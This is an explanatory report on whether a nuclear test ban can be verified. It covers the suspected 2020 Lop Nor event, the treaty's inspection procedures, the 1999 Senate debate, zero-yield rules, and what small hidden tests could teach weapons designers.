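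The United States may know more than it has published. Stone lists other evidence that could reveal a small test, including images of a containment vessel before it is installed, intercepted conversations between weapons scientists and radioactive gas collected by American aircraft. According to Khomenko's account of the *Washington Post* report, American intelligence agencies believe that China has carried out a series of very small tests. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether there was any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

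Such intelligence could reasonably change how a government reads the seismic signal. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the event was an explosion:

odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an explosion is to produce the recorded signal than an earthquake is. Suppose it is 10. A seismologist who believes that one in 1,000 such tremors near Lop Nor is an explosion should raise that probability to about 1 percent. An American official whose secret sources already suggest an even chance of a test that afternoon should raise it to 91 percent. They can agree about the recording and still reach opposite conclusions, and the seismologist cannot check whether the official's initial estimate is sound.

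Some people with experience of American intelligence trust it. The New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* calls the claims "highly credible". Its writer once ran the State Department's assessments of arms control compliance, and Yeaw worked for him at the time. But American officials were also confident in 1997, when they wrongly suspected that an earthquake in the Kara Sea was a Russian nuclear test.

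China could do more than anyone to resolve the question. Its earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that foreigners mostly cannot use. Paul Richards, the Columbia University seismologist who disputed the claim of a North Korean test in 2010, told Stone that Chinese seismologists surely have the relevant data.

China has not published its recordings. Yeaw also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. SWP treats China's failure to offer a convincing explanation as a point against it. That is partly fair, but China routinely keeps its test site secret and might well refuse to explain even if it had nothing to hide.

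### Consultation and inspection under the treaty

If the treaty were in force, the United States could formally ask China to explain the event, and China would have to answer within 48 hours. The United States could also put the question through the treaty organization's Executive Council. The treaty encourages states to seek an explanation first, but they may request an inspection without doing so.

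Osugi suggests that the treaty's voluntary notices of large chemical explosions might have prevented the suspicion. That seems unlikely, because those notices cover explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and 5 to 20 tonnes of chemical explosive packed in rock would have been enough to produce this signal.

A request for an inspection may rely on IMS data, a state's own technical monitoring or both. The Executive Council has 51 members and must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 members can block an inspection. The United States would have to persuade 30 governments with one weak recording and any intelligence it was willing to share.

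It would also have to specify an inspection area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, extending no more than 50 km in any direction. The CTBTO's two locations are more than 50 km apart, so one inspection could not cover both, let alone the test site as well. The United States would probably have to use satellite images or other intelligence to choose a particular group of tunnels.

Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. After 25 days they send the Council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it. It can last 60 days and be extended by 70 more. The inspected state can protect sensitive places by declaring restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. Inspectors may negotiate limited access to these sites, but the rules still give a state some ability to keep them away from a tunnel.

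### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors would begin with evidence that fades quickly. They would fly over the area, look for fresh digging or cracked ground, measure gamma radiation, and sample the air, soil and gas in the ground for xenon and argon-37. They would also set out seismometers to record aftershocks too small for distant stations to detect. Later, they could look for a cavity using radar, artificial seismic waves, and electrical and gravity measurements.

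A deep cavity is hard to find from the surface. The weakening of gravity directly above it is approximately

Δg = GρV / z²

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ is the density of the missing rock, V is the volume of the cavity and z is its depth. A cavity for a fully decoupled 200-tonne explosion would have a volume of about 13,000 cubic metres. At a depth of 500 metres it would weaken gravity by about one part in a billion, less than portable instruments can usually measure. At 100 metres the effect would be 25 times as large and much easier to detect, but so shallow an explosion would be more likely to leak gas.

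The CTBTO rehearsed full inspections in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014. In Jordan, the inspectors searched nearly 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea for about five weeks, using 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows. Namibia hosted another exercise in 2026, in which the CTBTO planned to try out instruments for finding underground cavities. These exercises show that a team can bring its equipment to a remote place and search it systematically. But the organizers have to simulate the evidence of a nuclear explosion, so the exercises cannot measure how often inspectors would find a real test.

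The United States made its accusation five years and seven months after the event, and by then most of the evidence that inspectors rely on would have disappeared. The table shows how much of four isotopes would remain from a nuclear test in 2020 and from China's last announced test, in July 1996.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after two weeks | Left from June 2020 in February 2026 | Left from July 1996 in February 2026 |
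| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 16% | None | None |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 76% | Practically none | None |
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | 97% | 0.7% | Practically none |
| Cesium-137 | 30 years | 99.9% | 88% | 51% |

The daily number of aftershocks also falls, usually in roughly inverse proportion to the time since the main event, so there are about a hundredth as many on day 100 as on the first day. After more than five years, inspectors could not expect to tell any remaining aftershocks from ordinary small earthquakes.

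Cesium-137 lasts much longer, but China's earlier tests left plenty of it at Lop Nor, so finding some would prove nothing about 2020. Cerium-144 would be far more useful, because it is a common fission product and practically none would remain from the tests of the 1990s. Finding it underground would point to a more recent explosion. But it does not escape as a gas, so inspectors would probably have to drill into the explosion cavity to get a sample. Drilling requires another vote, by a majority of the Council, and a much more precise location than a single seismic station can provide.

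## The 1999 Senate debate over how sensitive verification must be

The United States Senate rejected the CTBT on 13 October 1999. The treaty needed 67 votes and received 48, with 51 against and one "present". Both sides accepted that some very small tests would escape detection. They disagreed about how large a hidden test could be, what a state could learn from it, and how sure the Senate had to be before it approved the treaty.

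### How the treaty came to a vote

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Democrats repeatedly asked for hearings, and all 45 of them wrote to Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, but for two years the Republican leaders did not bring the treaty forward. On 30 September 1999, the majority leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within two weeks. Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the treaty, said that senators had urged and even goaded Lott to schedule a vote, and that Lott had responded when the treaty was sure to lose (Congressional Record, 1999).

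The Democrats accepted the offer but soon wanted to postpone the vote. Lott would agree only if Clinton promised not to ask for a vote during 2000, an election year, which Clinton would not do. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reports that on 11 October, when the treaty was far short of the votes it needed, Clinton asked in writing for a delay. Changing the schedule required unanimous consent. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *United States and CTBT*, the Oklahoma Republican James Inhofe stayed in the chamber throughout the debate so he could object.

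The schedule allowed 14 hours of debate and one amendment from each side. According to the Congressional Record for 13 October, Lott said that only one other recent treaty, on chemical weapons, had taken as many hours on the floor. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, countered that the Senate had held 23 days of hearings and nine days of debate on a 1987 missile treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee gave the CTBT a single day of hearings. The physicist Richard Garwin testified there about verification, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that no scientist did. The witnesses included no seismologist.

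### Verification and the other objections

According to Specter's speech, Jon Kyl of Arizona, who argued the Republican case on the floor, focused on whether the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing them and whether it could verify that other states were complying.

Many opponents cared more about reliability. Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, spent most of his testimony on it, arguing that a weapon deters nobody unless its owner knows it works. The government planned to rely on a programme of laboratory experiments, computer simulations and inspections of ageing warheads, but some of the necessary computers and facilities were years from completion. On 8 October the directors of the three American weapons laboratories issued a joint statement, printed in that day's Congressional Record. They were confident that the programme could maintain the weapons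 without nuclear tests if it received full support, but they could not guarantee this indefinitely.

Better sensors would not have answered these objections. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* called the treaty unverifiable, but said its most important flaw was that it would lead the United States towards nuclear disarmament. It is therefore hard to say how many votes a more sensitive network would have changed.

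Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, however, connected the two issues in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), the record of its hearing on 7 October 1999. She argued that the United States would keep its promise not to test, while some other governments would cheat. A secret foreign test would matter more if the United States had given up its own right to test.

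### The case that the ban was unverifiable

The opponents' argument began with the treaty's limit of zero. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee how that limit came about. At first, all five recognized nuclear powers wanted a private understanding that would let them continue very small tests. Russia proposed a limit of 10 tonnes. The United States wanted a much lower one, because its long experience let it learn from explosions with almost no yield. Other countries learned of the dispute and insisted on a ban with no exceptions. Clinton accepted zero in August 1995, and Russia followed in April 1996.

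The negotiators therefore settled on zero yield for political reasons, not because monitors could check it. Distant stations could not have reliably checked a 10-tonne limit either. Under the final rule, a state may use high explosives to compress plutonium as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction follows. This rule is hard to enforce. For example, Garwin, who supported the treaty, pointed out that seismic stations cannot distinguish 200 pounds of high explosive from 200 pounds of high explosive plus one pound of nuclear yield.

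Troy Wade, a former head of the government's nuclear weapons programmes, contrasted the test ban with the 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kt. Before ratifying that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had measured each other's tests to prove they could check the limit. Wade said this experiment did nothing to show that anyone could routinely detect low-yield tests. Ronald Lehman, a former director of the government's arms control agency, pointed out that the Senate had approved the resulting verification rules by 98 votes to 0. He wanted to lower the limit step by step as verification improved.

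The next argument was that a cavity could hide a larger explosion by muffling its seismic waves. Supporters conceded this. In a *Senate Floor Speech*, Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen as saying that the United States "would not be able to detect every evasively conducted test". Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat who backed the treaty, admitted much the same in the Congressional Record on 12 October.

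Opponents then had to show that such tests mattered. Garwin himself mentioned that Russian experts were interested in weapons with yields of only a few tonnes, which Russia might be able to test unobserved. Lehman warned against assuming that other states needed the same kinds of tests, or the same confidence in their weapons, as the United States. That warning also weakens the argument about cheating, because a state that can trust an untested weapon has less reason to risk a secret test. But the ban would also do less to stop that state from getting the weapon.

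Kirkpatrick also doubted that the treaty's institutions would work. The Executive Council, which votes on inspections, has 51 seats divided among regions. North America and Western Europe together have ten, and Kirkpatrick objected that none was reserved for the United States. Ledogar replied that the rules for filling some of each region's seats favour states with relevant nuclear capabilities, many monitoring stations and large contributions to the budget. The United States would almost certainly qualify. But one seat would not secure an inspection, and Kirkpatrick expected the council to vote on political grounds, as she thought United Nations bodies usually did.

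### The CIA's assessment

On 3 October, three days after Lott made his offer, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Russia was complying. The Federation of American Scientists (2000), a group that works on arms control, called the article one of the most damaging to the treaty's chances. Twice that September, Russia had carried out what might have been nuclear explosions at its Novaya Zemlya test site, but the CIA's analysts could not firmly conclude what they were from seismic and other data. Congressional staff had heard the CIA's assessment before Lott scheduled the vote.

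Kirkpatrick told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the CIA had publicly acknowledged it could not detect low-yield tests. That went further than the newspaper's account, which relied on officials and said the CIA had trouble identifying events it already knew about. Garwin said the ground had been so quiet on 23 September that Scandinavian arrays could have detected an explosion of about one tonne at Novaya Zemlya. His claim and the CIA's assessment are compatible, because detecting a small explosion does not show whether it was nuclear.

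Russia had reportedly been conducting permitted experiments, with no nuclear yield, at Novaya Zemlya since 1998. Activity at the site therefore did not prove that Russia was cheating, but the experiments could hide a test with a very small yield. Suspicions about the site had been wrong before, most recently over a 1997 earthquake in the Kara Sea.

John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, also raised the concern, in a floor statement in the Congressional Record, that the intelligence agencies had decided on their own initiative to update their estimate of how well they could monitor the treaty. They expected to finish around the end of the year. This was a good reason to postpone the vote, as many of the treaty's supporters wanted, but weak evidence that monitoring was inadequate, since nobody yet knew what the new estimate would conclude.

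### The supporters' reply

Supporters of the treaty argued that tests too small to detect would have little military use. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that such tests would do little to help a state develop new or more advanced weapons. She was confident that the United States would detect any test that could damage its security.

Garwin gave the technical argument. He expected the IMS to have a good chance of detecting a 1 kt explosion anywhere, and much smaller explosions in many places. A useful test of a thermonuclear weapon, the type on all deployed American, Russian and Chinese strategic missiles, would need a yield of about 10 kt. The hearing's testimony and documents included many other yields.

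| Yield | Why it came up |
| --- | --- |
| Under 4 pounds (1.8 kg) | Past American experiments with a tiny nuclear yield, now banned |
| About 1 tonne | Detectable at Novaya Zemlya on a quiet day, according to Garwin |
| A few tonnes | Small weapons that interested some Russian experts |
| 10 tonnes | The limit Russia proposed during the negotiations |
| 100 tonnes | Sometimes missed but often detected, according to Garwin |
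| 500 tonnes | Enough to study an early stage in the working of a modern weapon |
| 1 kt | A good chance of detection anywhere, according to Garwin |
| About 10 kt | A useful test of a thermonuclear weapon |
| 150 kt | The limit in the 1974 treaty |

A cavity with a muffling factor of 20 would make the 10 kt explosion that a state would need look like one of 500 tonnes, below the 1 kt that the network could detect. Garwin's conclusion therefore required either that the network could detect explosions smaller than 1 kt or that a cavity for a 10 kt explosion was impractical. Both had good support, though he did not set out the calculation.

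At the hearing, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, quoted a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that continued tests of up to 500 tonnes could add to long-term confidence in American weapons. Garwin, who co-wrote the study, said that Brownback had misread it. The full text partly supports both men, because it finds some benefit in such tests but gives them a lower priority than other ways of maintaining the weapons. The finding also matters for verification, because if the United States could learn something from 500-tonne tests, so might Russia, and it might be able to hide them in a cavity.

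Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, overstated the opposite case when he said that no rogue state could develop a nuclear weapon without tests that others would almost certainly detect. Garwin told the same hearing that simple weapons could be built without testing, and that the United States had not tested the Hiroshima design before using it. Cohen made the more defensible claim in his 6 October testimony that a ban would deny a rogue state high confidence in its designs (International Information Programs, *Cohen Testimony on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1999). General John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine these disputes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*.

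Supporters also argued that the treaty would improve American monitoring. Biden counted 31 planned stations in Russia, 11 in China and 17 in the Middle East, where the United States could not simply install its own. Ledogar said the negotiators had secured nearly all the stations and technologies that American intelligence agencies had asked for. He had also won the right to use American satellite and other intelligence when requesting an inspection, despite strong objections from countries that saw this as a licence to spy.

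The argument about stations is much weaker now, because the CTBTO has built most of them even though the treaty never entered into force, and the United States receives their data without having ratified it. But the United States still has no right to request an inspection.

### Deterrence and enforcement

A monitoring system can prevent cheating without detecting every test, provided that the risk puts states off. A state keeps what it learns from a test even if others catch it. On a simple view, cheating is therefore worthwhile when

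G > pC

where G is the value of what the state learns, p is the chance that others catch it and C is the cost it then pays. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, a test is worth the risk only if the knowledge is worth more than a tenth of the penalty.

Supporters thought G was small for any test with a good chance of escaping detection. Garwin added that a secret test could not intimidate anyone, because the state could not boast about it. Albright argued that C would rise as more countries joined the treaty.

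Opponents replied that C might be close to zero. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that serious penalties would have to come from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia and China could veto them. Kirkpatrick recalled that Iraq had sat on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency while secretly trying to build nuclear weapons. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who had long supported arms control, opposed the treaty partly because it provided so few ways to punish a state caught cheating.

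More sensors cannot fully make up for weak enforcement. If the penalty in the example above fell to a tenth of its former size, the chance of catching the state would have to rise from 10 percent to 100 percent to deter it equally well. The value of p depends on persuasion as well as detection, because a state faces little penalty if its accusers cannot convince other governments that it broke the treaty.

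Ledogar told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had opposed giving the treaty organization power to impose sanctions. It did not want an international body to act as "judge, jury and jailer", and preferred to leave penalties to the Security Council, where it has a veto. This answers the charge that American negotiators had overlooked enforcement, but Russia and China also have vetoes and could block penalties against themselves. The United States and its allies could still impose their own penalties, as they could without the treaty. The treaty would help mainly by making a test clearly unlawful, which might persuade more countries to join in imposing penalties.

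### Effective verification

At 1988 Senate hearings on a treaty to eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the veteran American arms negotiator Paul Nitze set out a standard for how much verification is enough. As quoted by the Arms Control Association, he considered verification effective if the United States could detect a "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

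By this standard, a treaty can be verifiable even if some violations go undetected. A few hidden missiles would not change the balance between two large arsenals, and a state that tried to hide hundreds would probably reveal itself before it had finished. What monitors have to detect therefore depends on how much harm a violation could do, and how quickly.

Nuclear tests fit the standard less easily than missiles because a state can destroy a forbidden missile but can't undo what it learned from a test. The United States could deny it the benefit only indirectly, for example by strengthening its own forces or resuming its own tests before the state turned its knowledge into a weapon. There would usually be some time to respond, because developing a new weapon generally takes years. But the United States would first have to identify the event as a nuclear test, and a doubtful event can remain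 in dispute for years.

Kirkpatrick applied a much stricter standard when she told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty "cannot be verified" because low-yield tests would escape detection. Under a zero-yield ban, that objection would still apply if the network could detect explosions of 100 tonnes, 10 tonnes or even one tonne, so adding stations could not resolve it. The only ways to resolve it would be to place instruments beside every possible test, which would require knowing where to look, or to allow small tests.

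Lehman's proposal for a higher limit was more practical. With a limit of 1 kt, for example, monitors would have had a good chance of detecting a violation, at least if the test wasn't conducted in a cavity. But the limit would have legalized the smaller tests that worried the treaty's opponents. It would also have required monitors to measure yields near the limit, and an estimate from seismic waves can be wrong by a factor of two.

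Many other opponents could have accepted Nitze's standard and still voted no, if they believed that a test of a few hundred tonnes was militarily significant. The Congressional Record for 12 October lists Nitze among the treaty's supporters. His standard shifts much of the argument from seismology to weapons design, because someone must decide which tests matter. It also gives little weight to a series of small violations, none of them important alone. When the Senate considered a treaty on long-range missiles, Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's standard that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

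### Who had to prove what

Senators who agreed about the sensors and the value of small tests could still vote differently. For example, Specter said in the Congressional Record that Warner had told Republican senators there was enough evidence to justify voting against the treaty. When Specter asked whether there was also enough to justify voting for it, Warner agreed that there was, depending on how a senator looked at the evidence.

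Specter acknowledged that monitoring would miss some low-yield tests, but he thought this a small danger compared with a nuclear arms race between India and Pakistan, which had both tested in 1998. Biden asked whether the United States would be better off with the treaty or without it. Albright told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that without a treaty other countries could "test without cheating and without limit". She added that anyone who waited for a 100 percent chance of detecting the smallest test might wait forever.

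Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, expected the treaty's supporters to prove much more. He said in the Congressional Record for 8 October that a great nation had to be cautious about signing broad treaties with countries that might not comply. He preferred agreements that involved only a few countries and had a fixed end date. The Constitution also puts the burden on a treaty's supporters by requiring two-thirds of the senators present to approve it.

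Seismologists could not settle the disagreement between two senators who agreed on the odds of detection but voted differently on the treaty. Suppose both believed there was an 80 percent chance that the United States would detect every militarily important test. One might vote yes because, without the treaty, monitoring would be no better and other states would be free to test, while the other might vote no because a 20 percent chance of missing an important test was too high for a permanent commitment.

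Without a treaty, other states could test freely, but so could the United States. Albright answered that the United States would give up little under the treaty, because it had stopped testing in 1992 and had no plans to resume. Wade disagreed because he thought it very likely that a future defect in an American weapon would require a test.

How much proof a senator should demand also depends on how easily the country could leave the treaty. If leaving were easy, a mistaken vote for ratification would do less harm. The treaty allows a state to withdraw when its supreme national interests are at stake, and Clinton promised to consider withdrawing if the government could no longer certify that an important type of weapon was safe and reliable. But Lehman told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that an American withdrawal might itself do harm, because it could provoke other states to test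 or give them an excuse.

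## What a state could gain from tests too small to detect

How much a hidden test matters depends on what the state learns from it, which varies with the yield and the state's experience. Russian designers might learn something useful from an explosion equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT, while a country building its first bomb would learn much less.

### Zero yield and subcritical experiments

The zero-yield rule allows an experiment to release a little nuclear energy. Any lump of plutonium undergoes some fission by itself, so a literal limit of zero would make no sense. During the negotiations the United States proposed a limit equivalent to 1.8 kg of TNT, and Britain proposed 45 kg. The nuclear powers could not agree on a figure and eventually banned any self-sustaining chain reaction instead.

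Weapons laboratories stay within this rule by conducting subcritical experiments, in which high explosives compress plutonium, but not enough to sustain a chain reaction. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, describe the difference with

dN/dt = αN

where N is the number of neutrons and α is the rate at which it grows or shrinks. As the explosive squeezes the plutonium, α rises, and it falls again as the plutonium flies apart. In a subcritical experiment it stays below zero throughout, so the fissions die out. In a supercritical one it is briefly above zero. If α were 5 per microsecond for one microsecond, the neutrons would multiply about 150-fold. At 20 per microsecond they would multiply almost 500 million-fold.

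A typical subcritical experiment has a nuclear yield equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, and none can exceed a few tens of grams. A hydronuclear test sustains a chain reaction for an instant but releases less nuclear energy than its high explosive releases. The treaty bans hydronuclear tests despite their small yields. A yield equivalent to 2 kg of TNT requires the fission of only 0.12 milligrams of plutonium, compared with about 1.2 kg in the Nagasaki bomb.

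### Disagreements about compliance

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. In a Heritage Foundation paper, *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (2011) warned that other states might not agree with the United States that the ban means zero yield. Later that year the US State Department published statements by the five recognized nuclear powers and concluded that all parties had understood the ban to cover any nuclear yield.

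Past practice partly supports Spring's worry. According to the National Research Council, American laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The largest had a nuclear yield of less than 5 grams, and President Eisenhower ruled that they were not nuclear weapon tests. The Soviet Union conducted about 90 such experiments up to 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classified anything with a yield below one tonne as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the official list of Soviet tests.

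Suspicions about Russia continued after the Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted a *New York Times* report that American intelligence agencies were bitterly divided over whether Russia was secretly conducting very small tests. In 2019 the US government alleged that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out supercritical tests. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues think President Trump probably had these allegations in mind when he ordered new tests in October 2025. The order was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that he gave it to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons.

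### Why remote sensors cannot verify zero yield

A state can set off a hydronuclear test inside a steel vessel in an underground chamber. The vessel holds in the radioactive material and much of the shock. Any shaking that escapes could also have come from a permitted subcritical experiment. Russia defines hydronuclear tests as having yields of up to 100 kg, about a fiftieth of the smallest explosion that seismometers at a test site could reliably detect.

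More sensitive stations would not solve the problem, because no distant signal shows whether α was above zero. The National Research Council thought that even permanent monitoring at the site might fail to distinguish hydronuclear from subcritical experiments. Other intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation, might still reveal a violation.

### Measurements at test sites

States could agree to let inspectors measure experiments directly. Shalikashvili (2001), in *Letter to the President and Report on the Findings and Recommendations*, suggested placing neutron detectors in the tunnels, installing seismic stations near test sites and exchanging observers. The neutron detectors would have to be in place during the experiment.

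De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues studied a way to check afterwards. Fission leaves radioactive products in the vessel, and some of their gamma rays pass through its walls. Inspectors would place a detector 20 cm from the vessel and compare the gamma rays from each fission product with those from the remaining plutonium. Ignoring fission products that were already in the plutonium, the ratio of atoms just after the test is

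r = fY / (En)

where f is the number of atoms of the product made per fission, Y is the yield, E is the energy per fission and n is the number of plutonium atoms. The ratio does not reveal the yield directly. For example, doubling both the yield and the amount of plutonium leaves it unchanged. The walls also absorb some gamma rays, and the fission products decay.

To deal with these unknowns, the researchers simulated 66 million measurements. They varied the yield, the mass of plutonium (0.15 to 3 kg), the thickness of the vessel (3 to 8 cm) and the delay before the measurement (30 to 365 days). They then trained a machine-learning program on 82 gamma-ray ratios. For yields between 1 gram and 100 kg, its estimates were wrong by 12.4 percent on average.

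The program could also report only whether a test had exceeded an agreed limit, which would reveal less about the host's weapons. With a limit of 10 kg, it wrongly cleared 2 percent of tests with a 13 kg yield and wrongly flagged 13 percent of those with a 9 kg yield.

These results come entirely from simulations, and the program did badly on cases outside the range of its training data. Real debris might differ from the simulated debris in ways nobody has modelled. Inspectors would also need access to the right vessel, and a state that had cheated could show them a different one.

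Even an accurate yield measurement does not always show whether a test was legal. An experiment that yields more than a few tens of grams must have been supercritical, but one with a lower yield could have been supercritical or subcritical. The largest American experiment of 1958 to 1961 falls in this lower range, so measuring its yield alone could not have shown a violation.

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore suggest replacing zero yield with a limit that inspectors can check, perhaps around 1 gram. They are fairly confident that such a limit would stop inexperienced states from using these tests to develop new warheads, but unsure how much it would restrain the nuclear powers. It would legalize some very small supercritical tests and could ban the largest subcritical ones. Adopting it would also reopen a question that took the original negotiators years to settle.

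### What each yield could teach

A country with enough highly enriched uranium could build simple bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima without any nuclear test. South Africa built six. Tests matter more for weapons that are lighter or use less nuclear material.

Most modern designs are boosted, meaning a little fusion fuel inside the bomb produces extra neutrons that make the fission more efficient. In a thermonuclear weapon, a fission explosion called the primary sets off a larger second stage. In 2012, the National Research Council assessed what states could learn from tests at each yield.

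| Yield | Chance of hiding the test | State with little experience | State with long experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 tonne | Likely to escape detection | Practice with weapons physics | Safety tests, and checks of some unboosted designs and computer models |
| 1–100 tonnes | May escape, depending on the place | Safety tests and work on unboosted designs | Weapons with yields well below 1 kt |
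| 100 tonnes–1 kt | Likely to be detected unless the state conceals it | Better implosion designs | Full tests of compact weapons up to 1 kt, and checks of existing weapons |
| 1–10 kt | Unlikely to be concealable | First work on boosted weapons, and eventually some low-yield thermonuclear ones | Low-yield boosted and thermonuclear weapons |
| Over 10 kt | Not concealable | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New strategic weapons |

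From tests below 100 tonnes, a newcomer would mainly gain practice. Safety tests check that a weapon will not produce a significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off accidentally at one point, which may not be a newcomer's first concern. The National Academy of Sciences also noted in 2002 that each hydronuclear test of a weapon design needs almost as much plutonium or uranium as a complete bomb, and these materials are scarce.

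Russia could gain more. The Academy thought Russia could develop a 10-tonne battlefield weapon with reasonable confidence using only hydronuclear tests in the kilogram range. But it could also get such a weapon by modifying a larger one it had already tested, so a successful secret test would not necessarily give Russia a new capability.

Between 100 tonnes and 1 kt, an experienced state could test a small weapon at full yield. It could also partly develop a new thermonuclear primary, especially towards the top of the range. However, Russia and China already have fully tested primaries, and replacing one with a partly tested design would make their weapons less reliable. A newcomer could use tests in this range to improve an implosion bomb. The Academy thought that tests of 1 to 2 kt might help a newcomer develop a somewhat lighter unboosted weapon with a yield of 10 to 20 kt, which would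 be easier to put on a short-range missile.

A state could gain much more from tests above 1 kt, but the risk of detection is also much greater. The Council concluded that Russia and China would need several multi-kiloton tests to deploy a strategic weapon outside the range of their past designs. Any other country would need tests of that size to have confidence in a modern thermonuclear weapon.

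A test ban can therefore limit new designs without limiting the size of an arsenal. The Academy's 2002 report put China's force at about 20 intercontinental missiles, and the Council's 2012 report put it at 50 to 75. China announced no tests between the two reports.

### The reviews of 2001, 2002 and 2012

All three official reviews after the Senate vote found that hidden tests would pose little danger to the United States. Their reasoning follows Nitze's standard of effective verification. Shalikashvili pointed out that the states best able to hide a test and learn from it have the least to gain, because they already have advanced weapons. States new to nuclear weapons have more to gain, but they would find it harder to build a leak-proof cavity and keep the yield low.

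The Academy compared three situations: every state obeyed the ban, some states cheated within the limits of monitoring, or no treaty existed. It concluded that such cheating would take away "very little" of the benefit of a ban that everyone obeyed, and that the worst case without a treaty was much more dangerous than this cheating. India and Pakistan, for example, could openly develop thermonuclear weapons, and more countries might follow. After Trump's order, Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that experts held a similar view. They expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and use them to catch up.

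The Council made no recommendation on ratification. It accepted that, with or without the treaty, states could develop weapons that threatened their neighbours, but judged that the United States could respond without testing, because it had or could build weapons at least as capable. If the United States ever needed an untested type of weapon to respond to an adversary's progress, it could withdraw from the treaty.

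The reviews measured the danger to the United States, and other countries might judge it differently. A new Russian battlefield weapon would matter more to Russia's neighbours than to the United States. The Academy said that a few more tests could improve Indian or Pakistani weapons much more than Russian or Chinese ones.

### The continuing objections

Spring argued in 2011 that a zero-yield ban still could not be verified. He quoted the American official Ellen Tauscher, who admitted that a state might carry out a test too small to detect but called this "far-fetched". Spring's objection is stronger than her reply, because a contained hydronuclear test is well within Russia's abilities. A better reply is that Russia would gain little from one.

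Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, disputed that answer as well. He argued in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) that other states could use small tests to confirm that their weapons still worked, while American weapons stayed in storage with possible hidden defects. In 1995 the American weapons laboratories had asked to conduct tests somewhere below 1 kt to check the first stage of their weapons, but the government chose a limit of zero. Robinson told the Senate in 1999 that obeying zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection would put the United States at "an intolerable disadvantage".

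The Council agreed that hydronuclear tests could help Russia maintain or modernize its weapons, partly because Soviet designers had relied on them more than American designers had. But the heads of the American laboratories told the Council that, even if allowed to conduct such tests, they would rather spend the money on computer models and other experiments. The Academy added that secret tests for maintenance would leave Russia no more dangerous than if it could maintain its weapons without them. Such tests would give Russia an advantage only if the United States could not keep its own weapons reliable. This part of the dispute depends on how well laboratories can detect ageing in warheads, which monitoring stations cannot measure.

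Robinson also said that other states could conduct useful tests undetected in rooms the size of an apartment. That is plausible only for very small yields. Fully muffling a 1 kt explosion requires a cavity of about 65,000 cubic metres, so a room of 250 cubic metres could fully muffle an explosion of only about 4 tonnes.

His stronger argument was that a cheater would avoid its closely watched test site and choose somewhere remote. The Council acknowledged that monitoring might be weaker elsewhere, but replied that developing a new weapon takes many instruments and several tests, which would be hard to hide anywhere.

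Robinson thought the 2002 panel was biased towards the treaty and called its membership "a stacked deck", although the Arms Control Association notes that the panel included three former directors of the weapons laboratories. He reviewed the 2012 report before publication and thought it was much better.

### The risk of repeated tests

A state that needs several tests has to escape detection every time. If each test has a probability p of detection, and the chances are independent, the probability that monitors detect at least one of n tests is

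P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.10 and n = 5, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

| Number of tests | 10% risk per test | 2% risk per test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 22 | 90% | 36% |

One test is worth the risk only if the knowledge gained is worth more than 10 percent of the penalty for a detection. For five tests, the threshold rises to 41 percent, assuming the penalty is the same however many tests the state has carried out. The Council warned that a single test could sometimes be enough, for example to confirm that a warhead repair had worked.

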